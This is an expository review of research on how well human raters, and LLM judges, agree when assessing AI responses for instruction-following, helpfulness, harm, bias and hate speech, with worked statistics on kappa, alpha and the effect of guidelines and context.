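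On the 100 cases, GPT-4 matched the experts' majority verdict 88% of the time when it judged instruction-following by finding and checking each added constraint. It matched only 67% of the time when it scored overall quality out of 10 and the researchers counted any score above 5 as a pass. The 88% is higher than the experts' agreement with one another, but that doesn't mean GPT-4 is the better judge. A majority of three cancels out one expert's mistake, so it is easier to match than a single expert.

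Agreement on vaguer requirements is harder to determine. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models write marketing emails, memos and similar texts under up to 20 constraints. Two experts read 250 responses and judged whether each complied with a particular constraint that a program can't check, such as "use unambiguous language" or "substantiate every claim".

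The experts' agreement was 0.94, but Purpura and colleagues call this only "inter-human agreement" and don't say whether it is a percentage or a kappa. The difference matters because the models met most of these constraints nearly every time. According to the study's LLM judge, compliance averaged about 94% over the eight constraints. Two raters who guessed at random, each marking 94% of responses as compliant, would agree on 89% of them. If 0.94 is raw agreement, kappa would be only about 0.47, and if 0.94 is a kappa, the experts agreed on about 99% of the responses. The experts may have been stricter than the LLM judge, which would narrow the gap between these two readings.

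Sometimes a rater can't tell whether the AI met a requirement. *OCTAVE* (2026) tests AI models on building complete browser games. One person played each of 67 games and marked its requirements as satisfied, not satisfied or indeterminate. The rating was indeterminate for 17% of the 182 requirements labeled public and 28% of the 125 labeled hidden. Most studies don't offer that option, so raters who can't tell have to guess, and their guesses are included in the agreement figure.

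An LLM judge agreed with people on 62% of the requirements that people could decide. Agreement was lower on public requirements (a kappa of 0.161) than on hidden ones (0.430). People passed 85% of the public requirements and the judge passed 47%. Only one person judged each game, so we can't tell whether the players were lenient or the judge was harsh.

### What happens when researchers keep only the clear cases

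In 2023, Zeng and colleagues found 94% agreement on 419 pairs that they had chosen or rewritten to have a clear winner. The way they built 319 of those pairs explains why experts found them so clear.

Some pairs matched a weak model's answer to the instruction with a stronger model's or a person's answer to a similar but different instruction, so the better-written response was the one that missed the request. The researchers dropped any pair that a majority of eight ChatGPT verdicts got right, then checked the rest by hand and rewrote or discarded the doubtful ones. GPT-4 with a simple prompt chose correctly on 73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 93.5% of the 100 pairs from existing collections. An attentive person mostly had to notice that the better-written response answered a different request.

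Choosing which pairs to include can raise agreement even if the raters' judgment doesn't improve. Suppose 60% of the pairs in a collection have a clear winner, and raters agree on those 95% of the time. The other 40% have no clear winner, so raters agree on them only half the time, as they would by chance. Agreement over the whole collection is 77%. If the researchers remove the pairs without a clear winner, it rises to 95%.

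Throwing them out makes sense when the aim is to test LLM judges, because a test needs right answers. But the resulting figure is weak evidence about the requests users actually send.

### A short request with two readings

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the ethical judgment was easier than the instruction-following judgment. The researchers tested ways of steering AI models towards a topic or away from toxic language. To check their LLM judge, team members divided about 1,200 responses among themselves and scored each from 0 to 2 on three criteria. They also scored 200 responses for toxicity.

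| What the team and the LLM judge scored | Kappa | Same score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the response was free of toxic language | 0.856 | 86% |
| Whether the intended topic appeared | 0.779 | 84% |
| Fluency | 0.620 | 85% |
| Whether the response followed the prompt | 0.456 | 69% |

Most of the disagreement came from 176 cases in which the human gave 1 for instruction-following and the LLM judge gave 2. Typically, the prompt was "Explain a belief" and the response defined the word "belief" as a deep personal conviction. The judge counted this as following the prompt, but the humans wanted the model to pick a belief and explain it. If the scores had matched in those 176 cases, the human and the judge would have agreed 84% of the time, the same as for the topic.

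The human raters disagreed with a machine here but seem to have agreed with one another. Their average kappa was 0.82 on 30 further responses that they all scored, but this figure pools all the criteria, so it can't show whether agreement on instruction-following was lower. The toxicity result is little help with harder ethical questions such as the landlord's email, because toxic language is about the most obvious kind of harm and the raters themselves found it simpler to assess.

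The human raters were also on the team that compiled the prompts, so unlike outsiders, they knew what "Explain a belief" was for. The LLM judge had only those three words, which fit both readings.

### Open-ended requests

Agreement is much lower when a request states no requirements and raters choose the better of two responses. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each pair. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time on average (Fleiss' kappa 0.428), and all three chose the same report for 57.8% of the pairs.

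Agreement was highest for law and regulation (kappa 0.503) and science and technology (0.476), and lowest for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). The answer format was the same throughout, so these differences must come from the subject matter or from the experts who covered it. The study's explanation is that claims about law and science are easier to verify.

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two large collections of more ordinary requests, many of them from real users. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref.

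| What raters decided | Source | Chance-corrected agreement | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the AI refuse or comply? | Xu and colleagues | 0.89 | 95% |
| Did the AI refuse or comply? | Meguimtsop and colleagues | 0.878 | not given |
| Did the response meet this requirement? | Lee and colleagues | 0.877 | ≈97% |
| Did it meet every requirement? | *FollowBench* (2023) | not given | 85% |
| Which research report is better? | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 0.428 | 71% |
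| How helpful is each response? (HelpSteer2) | Zhang and colleagues | 0.389, weighted | not given |
| Which response is better overall? (MultiPref) | Zhang and colleagues | 0.268, weighted | not given |

Agreement falls toward the bottom of the table as requests become more open, but the answer format changes too. Raters judged a single response in the upper rows and chose between two in most of the lower rows. Choosing between two responses can still produce high agreement, such as the 94% on hand-picked pairs. Agreement is low when neither response is clearly the one the user asked for.

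### Why raters split over open-ended requests

Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs where raters chose opposite winners, leaving out those where every rater called a tie or had only a slight preference. Pairs with opposite winners made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Zhang and colleagues used the full set of HelpSteer2 labels because the version most researchers download leaves out items with high disagreement, and so would overstate agreement.

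They then sorted a sample of these split pairs by cause. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
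| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the AI lacked the ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response refused and the other complied | 5% | 4% |
| Both refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including false statements | 14% | 24% |

These shares are approximate because sorting the causes also took judgment. Three of the researchers labelled 50 pairs from each collection, and their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58 when the whole set of causes had to match.

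An example of an underspecified request is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response introduced itself as a server and described its virtues. The other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are ways of pretending to be a server, and the request doesn't specify which one the user wanted.

If the sample is typical, about 8% of all pairs in MultiPref (20% of the 39% that divide raters) and 5% in HelpSteer2 divide raters at least partly because the request has several readings. Differences in length divide raters about twice as often.

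The two causes are hard to separate, though. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Zhang and colleagues treat that as a difference in style, but the person who asked presumably wanted a long answer or a short one and didn't say which. If an operator's intentions include unstated wishes about length, format and technical level, most of the splits in the table are partly about intent, but if intentions cover only the task itself, they mostly reflect taste.

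The table also shows ethical disagreement. In MultiPref, 16% of the split pairs involved a refusal on safety grounds, such as declining to answer a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, compared with 20% where the request could be read in several ways. HelpSteer2 had no safety refusals among its sampled splits, so the comparison depends on what users asked.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models, which learn from human preference labels to score responses, favoured one response about as strongly when raters had split as when they had agreed. LLM judges also picked winners when raters had split. The judges marked models down for asking the user to clarify an underspecified request, although according to Herd, an AI that follows instructions should check with the user.

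### Giving raters the missing context

If raters disagree because a request leaves out information, they should agree more when that information is supplied. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They collected 3,580 requests from five datasets used to compare AI models. GPT-4o classified 76% of the requests as open-ended and 18% as incomplete, meaning that essential information was missing. Three AI models all judged that 1,881 of the requests, just over half, needed more context.

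The researchers then had AI models invent the context by writing follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one follow-up question is whether the user has hypertension, and the answer given is yes. In a check of 154 requests, most human validators found about 76% of the follow-up questions important.

In the main test, three human raters compared each pair of responses, with or without this context. Raters who saw the context began by checking whether each response suited each follow-up answer, then chose an overall winner or a tie. The test used 100 requests for each of three pairs of models.

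| Models compared | No context | Only raters had it | Raters and models had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose in all six comparisons, by about 3 to 9 points, but only the largest rise was statistically significant. LLM judges gained about 3 to 11 points, and all of their gains were significant.

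The percentages in the table are also less impressive than they look. They give the share of raters who sided with the majority, so an item scores 67% when two raters agree and the third doesn't. Three people choosing at random between two responses and a tie would average about 63%, or 75% if they never chose a tie. Without context, these raters may have done little better than guess. On the same measure, the experts who compared research reports would score about 86%.

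So context helped, but raters still disagreed a lot, perhaps because context doesn't settle every question of taste, or because both responses often suited the user equally well. Malaviya and colleagues found that human raters declared more ties when the models had also seen the context. They also report agreement of about 77% to 83% on pairs where one response met more of the stated needs than the other. But the baseline figures beside those numbers are identical to the ones for LLM judges, so it isn't clear how much human agreement rose.

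Context also changed which model raters preferred. Without it, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both raters and models had context, raters preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. Besides being noisier, raters without context were sometimes answering a different question from the one a particular user would care about.

Some apparent failures to follow instructions are failures to work out what the person meant. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) rewrote 653 real questions with pictures from Korean online forums to state what the askers had left out. For example, one question asked whether there were more baby dragons besides the three in the picture, and the rewrite named the video game and the quest. The rewrites raised scores by 8 to 22 points across six models, with GPT-5 going from 48.0% to 57.6%. Rewriting the questions helped GPT-5 more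 than letting it search the web did.

### Raters and the person who asked

The strongest reason to expect intentions to be easier to check than ethics is that one identifiable person, the user, knows what the request meant. But raters in these studies almost never asked the user. Three people checked the rewritten Korean questions against the pictures without asking the people who had posted the questions. An AI model generated the context for the coffee question, so it describes a possible user, not the one who typed the request.

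*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) collected satisfaction grades from users of a conversational search system and from three outside assessors who graded the same conversations. At least two of the three assessors gave the same grade on more than 85% of items. The assessors often confused "satisfactory" with "highly satisfactory", because some marked a good reply down for being long or lacking pictures.

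The assessors' agreement rose as they revised their grades and consulted one another. Such discussion can make assessors agree more with each other without making them agree more with the user, who isn't part of it. Agreement measured after discussion mainly reflects how well the assessors persuaded each other.

A more recent example is *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool that finds evidence about whether an AI test measures what its designers say it measures. Human raters judged whether the examples it retrieved were relevant, and Fleiss' kappa was low for several sets of examples. Raters marked some examples irrelevant even though they fitted the designer's intent, because the raters had read the description differently. One rater complained that the description was so broad that almost anything in the subject could count. The raters, who did not include the designer, were partly disagreeing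 about what the designer had meant.

Nobody else can verify a user's account of what a request meant, and the account is less reliable if the user gives it after reading the answer. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outside raters' labels with the labels that people gave to the emotions in their own posts. Some of the writers' labels looked wrong to the researchers, even after strict quality control, but the researchers kept them because outsiders likewise can't verify what a writer felt.

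## Rater panels judging harm, bias and ethics

Most of the studies so far had two or three people judge each item. That is enough to show that raters disagree about harm, but not whether one rater had unusual standards, different groups of people hold different standards, or almost any two people would disagree. Some researchers have therefore had dozens of raters, or a few specialists, judge the same responses.

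### A hundred people reading the same conversations

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States read the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. The people talking to the chatbot were trying to provoke it into an unsafe answer, often by bringing up race, politics or gender. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions under five headings:

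- harmful content, which could directly lead to serious and immediate harm
- unfair bias, which incites hatred against a person or group
- misinformation, meaning theories that are demonstrably false or outdated
- political affiliation, which covers taking up or playing down a controversial topic
- policy violations, such as endorsing a brand or a celebrity

Raters could answer yes, no or "unsure", and a "yes" to any question made their overall verdict "unsafe". The researchers dropped 19 raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The other 104 raters' overall verdicts were about 60% "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

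*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.241 for the DICES safety ratings. This means that two raters matched on about 61% of conversations, compared with about 48% expected by chance given the proportions of each label. The raters who judged harmful responses for Rao and colleagues agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.50.

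The rule for combining answers probably accounts for some of this. A rater who ticks "yes" by mistake on 2% of questions would mark about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe, because each conversation has 16 questions. The rule can also hide disagreement, since a rater who objects to bias and one who objects to misinformation both count as rating the conversation "unsafe". Aroyo and colleagues analyse only the overall verdict, so they give no separate agreement figures for bias, misinformation or the other headings.

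Low agreement between individuals doesn't make the panel's average unreliable. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, split the DICES raters at random into two halves and found that the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95. The median rater's own labels correlated with the overall average at only 0.51. A standard formula from measurement theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, connects the two kinds of figure:

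R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between two individual raters, k is the number of raters in each average, and R is the correlation between the averages. If r is 0.25, the average ratings of two 56-person panels will correlate at 0.95. A panel of this size can therefore measure quite precisely what share of people find a reply unsafe, even though its members often disagree.

Experts in online safety also labelled every conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of all conversations, while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts came from the team that writes the rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a policy that the crowd knew less well.

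### How much a rater's background explains

If people disagree about safety because they belong to different groups, members of the same group should agree with one another. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, tested this on DICES by dividing agreement within each group by agreement between that group and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means members agree with each other more than with outsiders.

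| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference, but some combinations of race and gender did. White men agreed with one another largely because they preferred "safe" to "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Their ratio was also the only one that stayed significant after a correction for testing many groups.

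Even the most cohesive group had an agreement score of only 0.24, so most of the disagreement is between people of the same race and gender. All the scores in the table are below the full pool's 0.241, probably because the two analyses treated "unsure" answers or the dropped raters differently. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that alpha may be low for large panels because they contain so many pairs of raters. That seems doubtful, since alpha averages over pairs and shouldn't fall as their number grows.

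Later work on the same data also found that raters' backgrounds explain little. Movva and colleagues measured how closely each rater's labels tracked GPT-4's, which varied about as much among raters of the same race and gender as across the whole panel. They caution that the groups are too small to rule out real differences. Xu, Derricks and colleagues used raters' demographics to predict their ratings in five datasets, and call the demographic signal in DICES weak. It was stronger in datasets about offensive, toxic and impolite language, although the size of the effect depends partly on each dataset's rating scale.

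All the DICES raters lived in the United States, which may be one reason their backgrounds mattered so little. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed D3, in which about 4,300 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media comments were. In most of the eight world regions, raters agreed significantly more with people from their own region than with outsiders. Raters over 50 from the Chinese cultural region had an agreement score of 0.137 among themselves and 0.061 with everyone else. But no region's internal agreement was above 0.143, so in D3 too, most of the disagreement was among people from the same region.

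### Images that some groups flag and others pass

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built a panel to study group differences. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs of a written prompt and the image an AI generated from it. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups, each a combination of gender, age and ethnicity, and 20 to 30 of them scored each pair for harm on a five-point scale. Reliability was 0.24, about the same as in DICES two years earlier. Low reliability is expected here because the researchers chose pairs on which earlier raters, trained in safety policy, had disagreed.

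The researchers then simulated the small panels that companies normally use. They drew five raters at random from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each panel's scores, and recorded which pairs only one panel would flag as unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and kept the pairs that came up in at least half of the draws.

The clearest differences were over bias, which covers hateful and stereotyped images. Of the 450 bias pairs, panels of South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 that the remaining raters passed. Panels of White raters passed 17 that everyone else flagged. So changing the ethnic make-up of a five-person panel would reverse its verdict on about one in 20 bias pairs. Women flagged 9 to 14 more pairs than men in each category of harm. Age made little difference to verdicts on violent or sexually explicit images.

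Raters scored how harmful they found each pair themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it. On the first question, a randomly chosen Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. On the second, the figure fell to 53%. The equivalent figure for women and men fell from 55% to 52%. People can agree that an image would hurt others while differing over how much it bothers them, so part of the disagreement depends on whose reaction the question is about.

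In DICES the experts were much stricter than the crowd, but in DIVE the policy-trained raters missed many of the bias pairs that the diverse panel considered harmful. They did better on explicit and violent images. Expertise therefore doesn't make raters stricter in general. It may make them better at spotting what the policy describes and worse at spotting stereotypes that have never been applied to them, but Rastogi and colleagues can't test this because they didn't collect the policy raters' demographics.

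### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Ordinary raters may disagree because they lack the training to recognise harm. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* with three certified psychiatrists, who have clinical guidelines and strong reasons to be careful. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice items, then scored each of the 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities without knowing which model had written it.

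The main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses rather than from the raters or error. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

| What the psychiatrists scored | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
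| Relevance to the user's query | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |

The psychiatrists agreed slightly more on relevance, the closest thing here to an instruction-following judgment, than on harm. This is one of the fairer comparisons available because the raters, responses and scale were the same for both. But the confidence intervals overlap, and agreement was poor on both.

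The lowest score was for boundaries, or how clearly the AI explains its limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. C said in an interview that a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A, who gave an average score of 3.8, was satisfied if the response didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help.

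Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. A simpler explanation is that each had a steady but different standard. Alpha estimates chance disagreement from pairs of ratings drawn from the whole pool, including pairs from the same person. If each rater stays close to a different usual score, two raters scoring the same response will differ more on average than two ratings drawn at random, and alpha drops below zero. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A had scored 4, but also to 92% of all responses.

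Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is normative. In the interviews, psychiatrist A put avoiding harm first, B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and C stressed cultural context. The researchers regard all three as legitimate clinical philosophies and argue that averaging the scores produces a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds. They also doubt that more discussion would help, because it might only pressure the experts to conform.

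The interviews support this reading for boundaries, but less clearly for the rest. B pointed out that raters have to imagine who is receiving the response and may each imagine someone different. A said that psychiatrists predict suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Raters with identical values could disagree for either reason, because both involve facts they didn't have. Each psychiatrist also scored each response only once, so the study can't show how often they would have given the same response a different score the second time.

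The harm scores are also hard to interpret, because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every quality but treat C's averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood as signs that C saw more harm than the others. Whichever way the scale runs, C's scores are bunched at one end, and skew lowers ICC and alpha as it does kappa. The researchers emphasise that raters disagreed more on responses about suicidal thoughts than on those about ADHD, but average deviation differed by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

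### Harm to people with disabilities

In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) studied harms that people with disabilities might recognise and others might miss. For example, a blind user who asks how to fry an egg might be told to touch the hot pan. The researchers wrote 175 prompts covering 12 kinds of harm and collected responses from three models. The four raters had expertise in accessibility or AI testing and, as a team, experience of disability.

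All four raters rated every prompt. They agreed closely on which type of disability it concerned (alpha 0.858), fairly well on how harmful it was from 1 to 5 (0.632), and less well on how severe the consequences would be (0.43 to 0.56). They agreed less on how bad a prompt was than on what it was about, although the number and type of answers also differed between the questions.

Two of the four then labelled each of the 525 responses harmful or safe. They gave the same label to 73% of them, with a mean kappa of 0.31. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest on pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability where it matters. Kim and colleagues argue that vague guidelines can't be the cause, because the raters agreed on clear-cut harms using the same guidelines. That is plausible, but the guidelines could still be clear about physical harm and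 vague about pity. The pity category has only 11 prompts, or 33 responses, so a few changed labels would move its kappa a lot.

The ratings of prompts suggest a different kind of disagreement, over how high to score harms rather than which harms are worse. The four raters' median scores ranged from 2 to 4, so one of them thought the typical prompt mildly harmful and another thought it quite harmful. But they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

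### Panels that agree

Some panels agree much more, such as the 17 raters in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, whose alpha was 0.799. Agreement was easier because testers had written the prompts to obtain help with illegal acts, disinformation or unethical behaviour, so a model that complied had usually done something most people would object to. The models also behaved very differently. About 11% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's responses were harmful, compared with 62% of Pixtral 12B's. Raters can easily sort a batch that mixes flat refusals with full compliance, which explains why they agreed much less on Claude's responses alone.

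The scale also defined scores by the severity of harm. A 3 meant noticeable harm that someone could manage or fix, and a 5 meant severe and possibly irreversible consequences. Raters were estimating what would happen if somebody used the response, and didn't have to decide whether it was demeaning or patronising.

Raters can also agree about bias. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two specialists judged whether responses were politically neutral, with an alpha of 0.72. Roughly 60% of the responses failed, so that alpha implies they matched about 87% of the time. When they judged which way the failures leaned, alpha fell to 0.65, just below the researchers' minimum of 0.67, though they now had three options instead of two. They worked from a detailed rubric, which probably helped them agree.

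### Everyday moral rules

All these studies concern AI responses, so raters had to consider what the AI wrote and what the user wanted as well as the moral question. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses only moral statements: 400 rules of thumb about everyday behaviour, taken from sources such as advice columns and an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Fifty Americans rated each rule in 2019 and 2020. Their alpha was −0.032, so two people rating the same rule agreed no more than two people rating different rules.

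Raters were asked how many people would agree with each rule, from under 1% to over 90%, so the low alpha doesn't prove that people share no moral norms. A survey could answer that question, and the raters may have been bad at guessing what other people think. Or most of the rules may have been so widely accepted that nearly all the answers fell in the top two options, in which case the low alpha comes from skew.

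### When one rater flags more than another

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people decide whether each of 1,050 responses went along with a malicious request. The two raters agreed on 92.57% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.664. One flagged 161 responses as harmful and the other 103.

The raters differed on 78 responses, and the first flagged 58 more responses than the second. So the first flagged 68 that the second passed, and the second flagged 10 that the first passed. Both raters flagged 93 responses, which is 90% of everything the second rater flagged.

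The table compares this with an invented pair of raters who also disagree on 78 responses but flag equally many.

| | Both flag | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | Neither flags | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 93 | 68 | 10 | 879 | 0.66 |
| Invented pair | 93 | 39 | 39 | 879 | 0.66 |

The real and invented pairs have the same kappa, but they disagree in different ways. In the real pair, the second rater mostly seems to have needed more evidence before calling a response harmful. If that rater had been less strict, so that both flagged 161 responses, as few as 20 of the 78 disagreements might have remained. The invented raters are equally strict but object to different things, so making one of them more or less strict wouldn't help them agree.

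A lopsided split can also arise when one rater objects to everything another rater objects to, plus one further type of content. To tell this from a difference in strictness, researchers need to look at the responses only one rater flagged. If these are borderline cases of every kind, the raters probably differ in strictness, but if they mostly concern one topic, the raters probably differ over that topic.

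### Telling thresholds, facts and values apart

Two people who read the landlord's email might disagree about it for three reasons, which a harmful-or-safe label would not distinguish. They might have different thresholds, so that both think it slightly wrong to leave out the tenant's right to challenge the increase, but only one thinks it wrong enough to make the email unacceptable. They might assume different facts, with one thinking the tenant already knows her rights and the other thinking she doesn't. Or they might agree on all of that but have different values, and disagree about whether a landlord owes a tenant this information.

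Threshold differences are the easiest to detect. If every rater scores the same items on a graded scale, researchers can check whether they all rank the items in the same order, as the raters in DisaBench did with categories of harm. In DIVE, women and men showed a similar pattern, with women flagging most of the images that men flagged and some others. Developers can deal with this kind of disagreement by deciding where to set a cutoff.

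Researchers can find disagreements over facts by giving some raters the missing information, as Malaviya and colleagues did with open-ended requests. The psychiatrists, for example, could have read a description of each imaginary patient, or given separate answers about what the patient would probably do next and whether the response was right. Some of the ethnic differences in DIVE may also be disagreements over facts, since a rater can't object to a stereotype without recognising it. Raters could also explain their scores in writing, and Rastogi and colleagues collected more than 5,000 such comments.

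Disagreement over values should survive both changes and run in both directions. Movva and colleagues found an example by comparing GPT-4's ratings with those of the DICES majority. GPT-4 rated as safe 27 conversations that most people called unsafe, and 17 of these contained harmless-looking advice on medical, legal, financial or personal matters. It rated as unsafe 21 that most people called safe, and in 15 of these the chatbot had made a biased remark or failed to object to a hateful one. People were stricter about advice and GPT-4 was stricter about prejudice, so neither was stricter overall. Because the comparison is between people and a model, it shows what a difference of values looks like in the data but not how common such differences are among people.

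Before concluding that two raters have different values, researchers also need to rule out the possibility that the raters are inconsistent in their own judgments. They could do this by having raters judge a sample of items twice, which would cost far less than recruiting another hundred people.

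## Experiments that change the question or the guidelines

Studies that give raters detailed rules about harm often report more agreement than studies that don't, but they also use different raters and items. To find out whether the rules cause the extra agreement, researchers have to show separate groups of raters the same items and change only the question or the guidelines. The clearest such experiment uses social media posts, not AI responses.

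### Three groups and the same 200 posts

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels on questions people disagree about. Under the descriptive paradigm, researchers ask raters for their own views, so the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. Under the prescriptive paradigm, researchers write one view into the guidelines and ask raters to apply it even if they disagree. A sociologist studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training a filter to enforce its policy needs prescriptive ones.

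Disagreement in a descriptive dataset may be what the researchers wanted to record, though it may also come from careless mistakes. In a prescriptive dataset, disagreement means that raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Röttger and colleagues think many datasets are neither descriptive nor prescriptive because their creators never chose between the two approaches.

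To illustrate the contrast, they recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in the same order. One group gave their personal opinions. Another used a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or a person for belonging to one. The third used detailed guidelines.

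| Group | Question | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 | ≈0.61 |
| Short definition | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | 72.5% | 0.15 | ≈0.59 |
| Detailed guidelines | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | 93.7% | 0.78 | ≈0.91 |

The detailed guidelines removed about three-quarters of the disagreement. Skew doesn't explain this, because chance agreement was similar in all three groups. Raw agreement and kappa imply that the less common answer made up about 20% of the labels in the personal-opinion and short-definition groups and about 17% in the guidelines group. AC1, calculated from the same figures, puts the groups in the same order.

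The posts were also hard to judge. Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, and they balanced each group by gender because they expected men and women to disagree. Even so, the raters with detailed guidelines agreed with each other about as often as the experts who judged hand-picked instruction pairs for Zeng and colleagues (94%).

The short definition didn't help at all, and the people who had it disagreed about much the same posts as the people who gave their own opinions. Raters who don't have enough rules seem to fall back on their personal views, whatever the question is. The guidelines group also saw a sentence asking them to disregard their own feelings, which the short-definition group didn't see. That one sentence seems unlikely to explain the 21-point gap, but the design can't rule it out.

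Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, had already found that giving raters a short definition didn't consistently raise agreement. They randomly assigned 56 people to judge 20 German tweets about refugees, either with Twitter's rule on hateful conduct above every tweet or with no definition. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every group and question. Six of the researchers, who knew the published definitions well, had earlier labelled tweets themselves, and their alpha was only 0.38.

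### What raters agree about once they have guidelines

Raters in the guidelines group had to decide whether a post matched a written description, rather than whether it was hateful. This is close to judging whether an AI followed instructions, with the guidelines in place of the user's request.

Suppose a housing association requires every letter about a rent increase to mention the tenant's right to challenge it. Raters given this rule will all find that the landlord's email breaks it, even those who see nothing wrong with the email. Their agreement shows that the rule is clear, but not that they share a view about what landlords owe their tenants.

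Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles for raters whose judgments developers use to train a chatbot. Raters can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what the community thinks, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible check on raters who extend the designers' judgment or report facts, but not on raters who represent the public, because the public itself doesn't agree. On this view, the 93.7% measures how well 20 strangers can stand in for the people who wrote the guidelines, and the 73.9% is the result of a very small opinion survey.

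Some projects also require raters to reach a set level of agreement before they start the main task. For *HateDay* (2024), a collection of tweets in several languages, 36 raters followed extensive guidelines and first practised on batches of 100 posts until their alpha reached 0.7. This alpha is weak evidence of how people naturally see hate speech, because the raters kept practising until they reached it.

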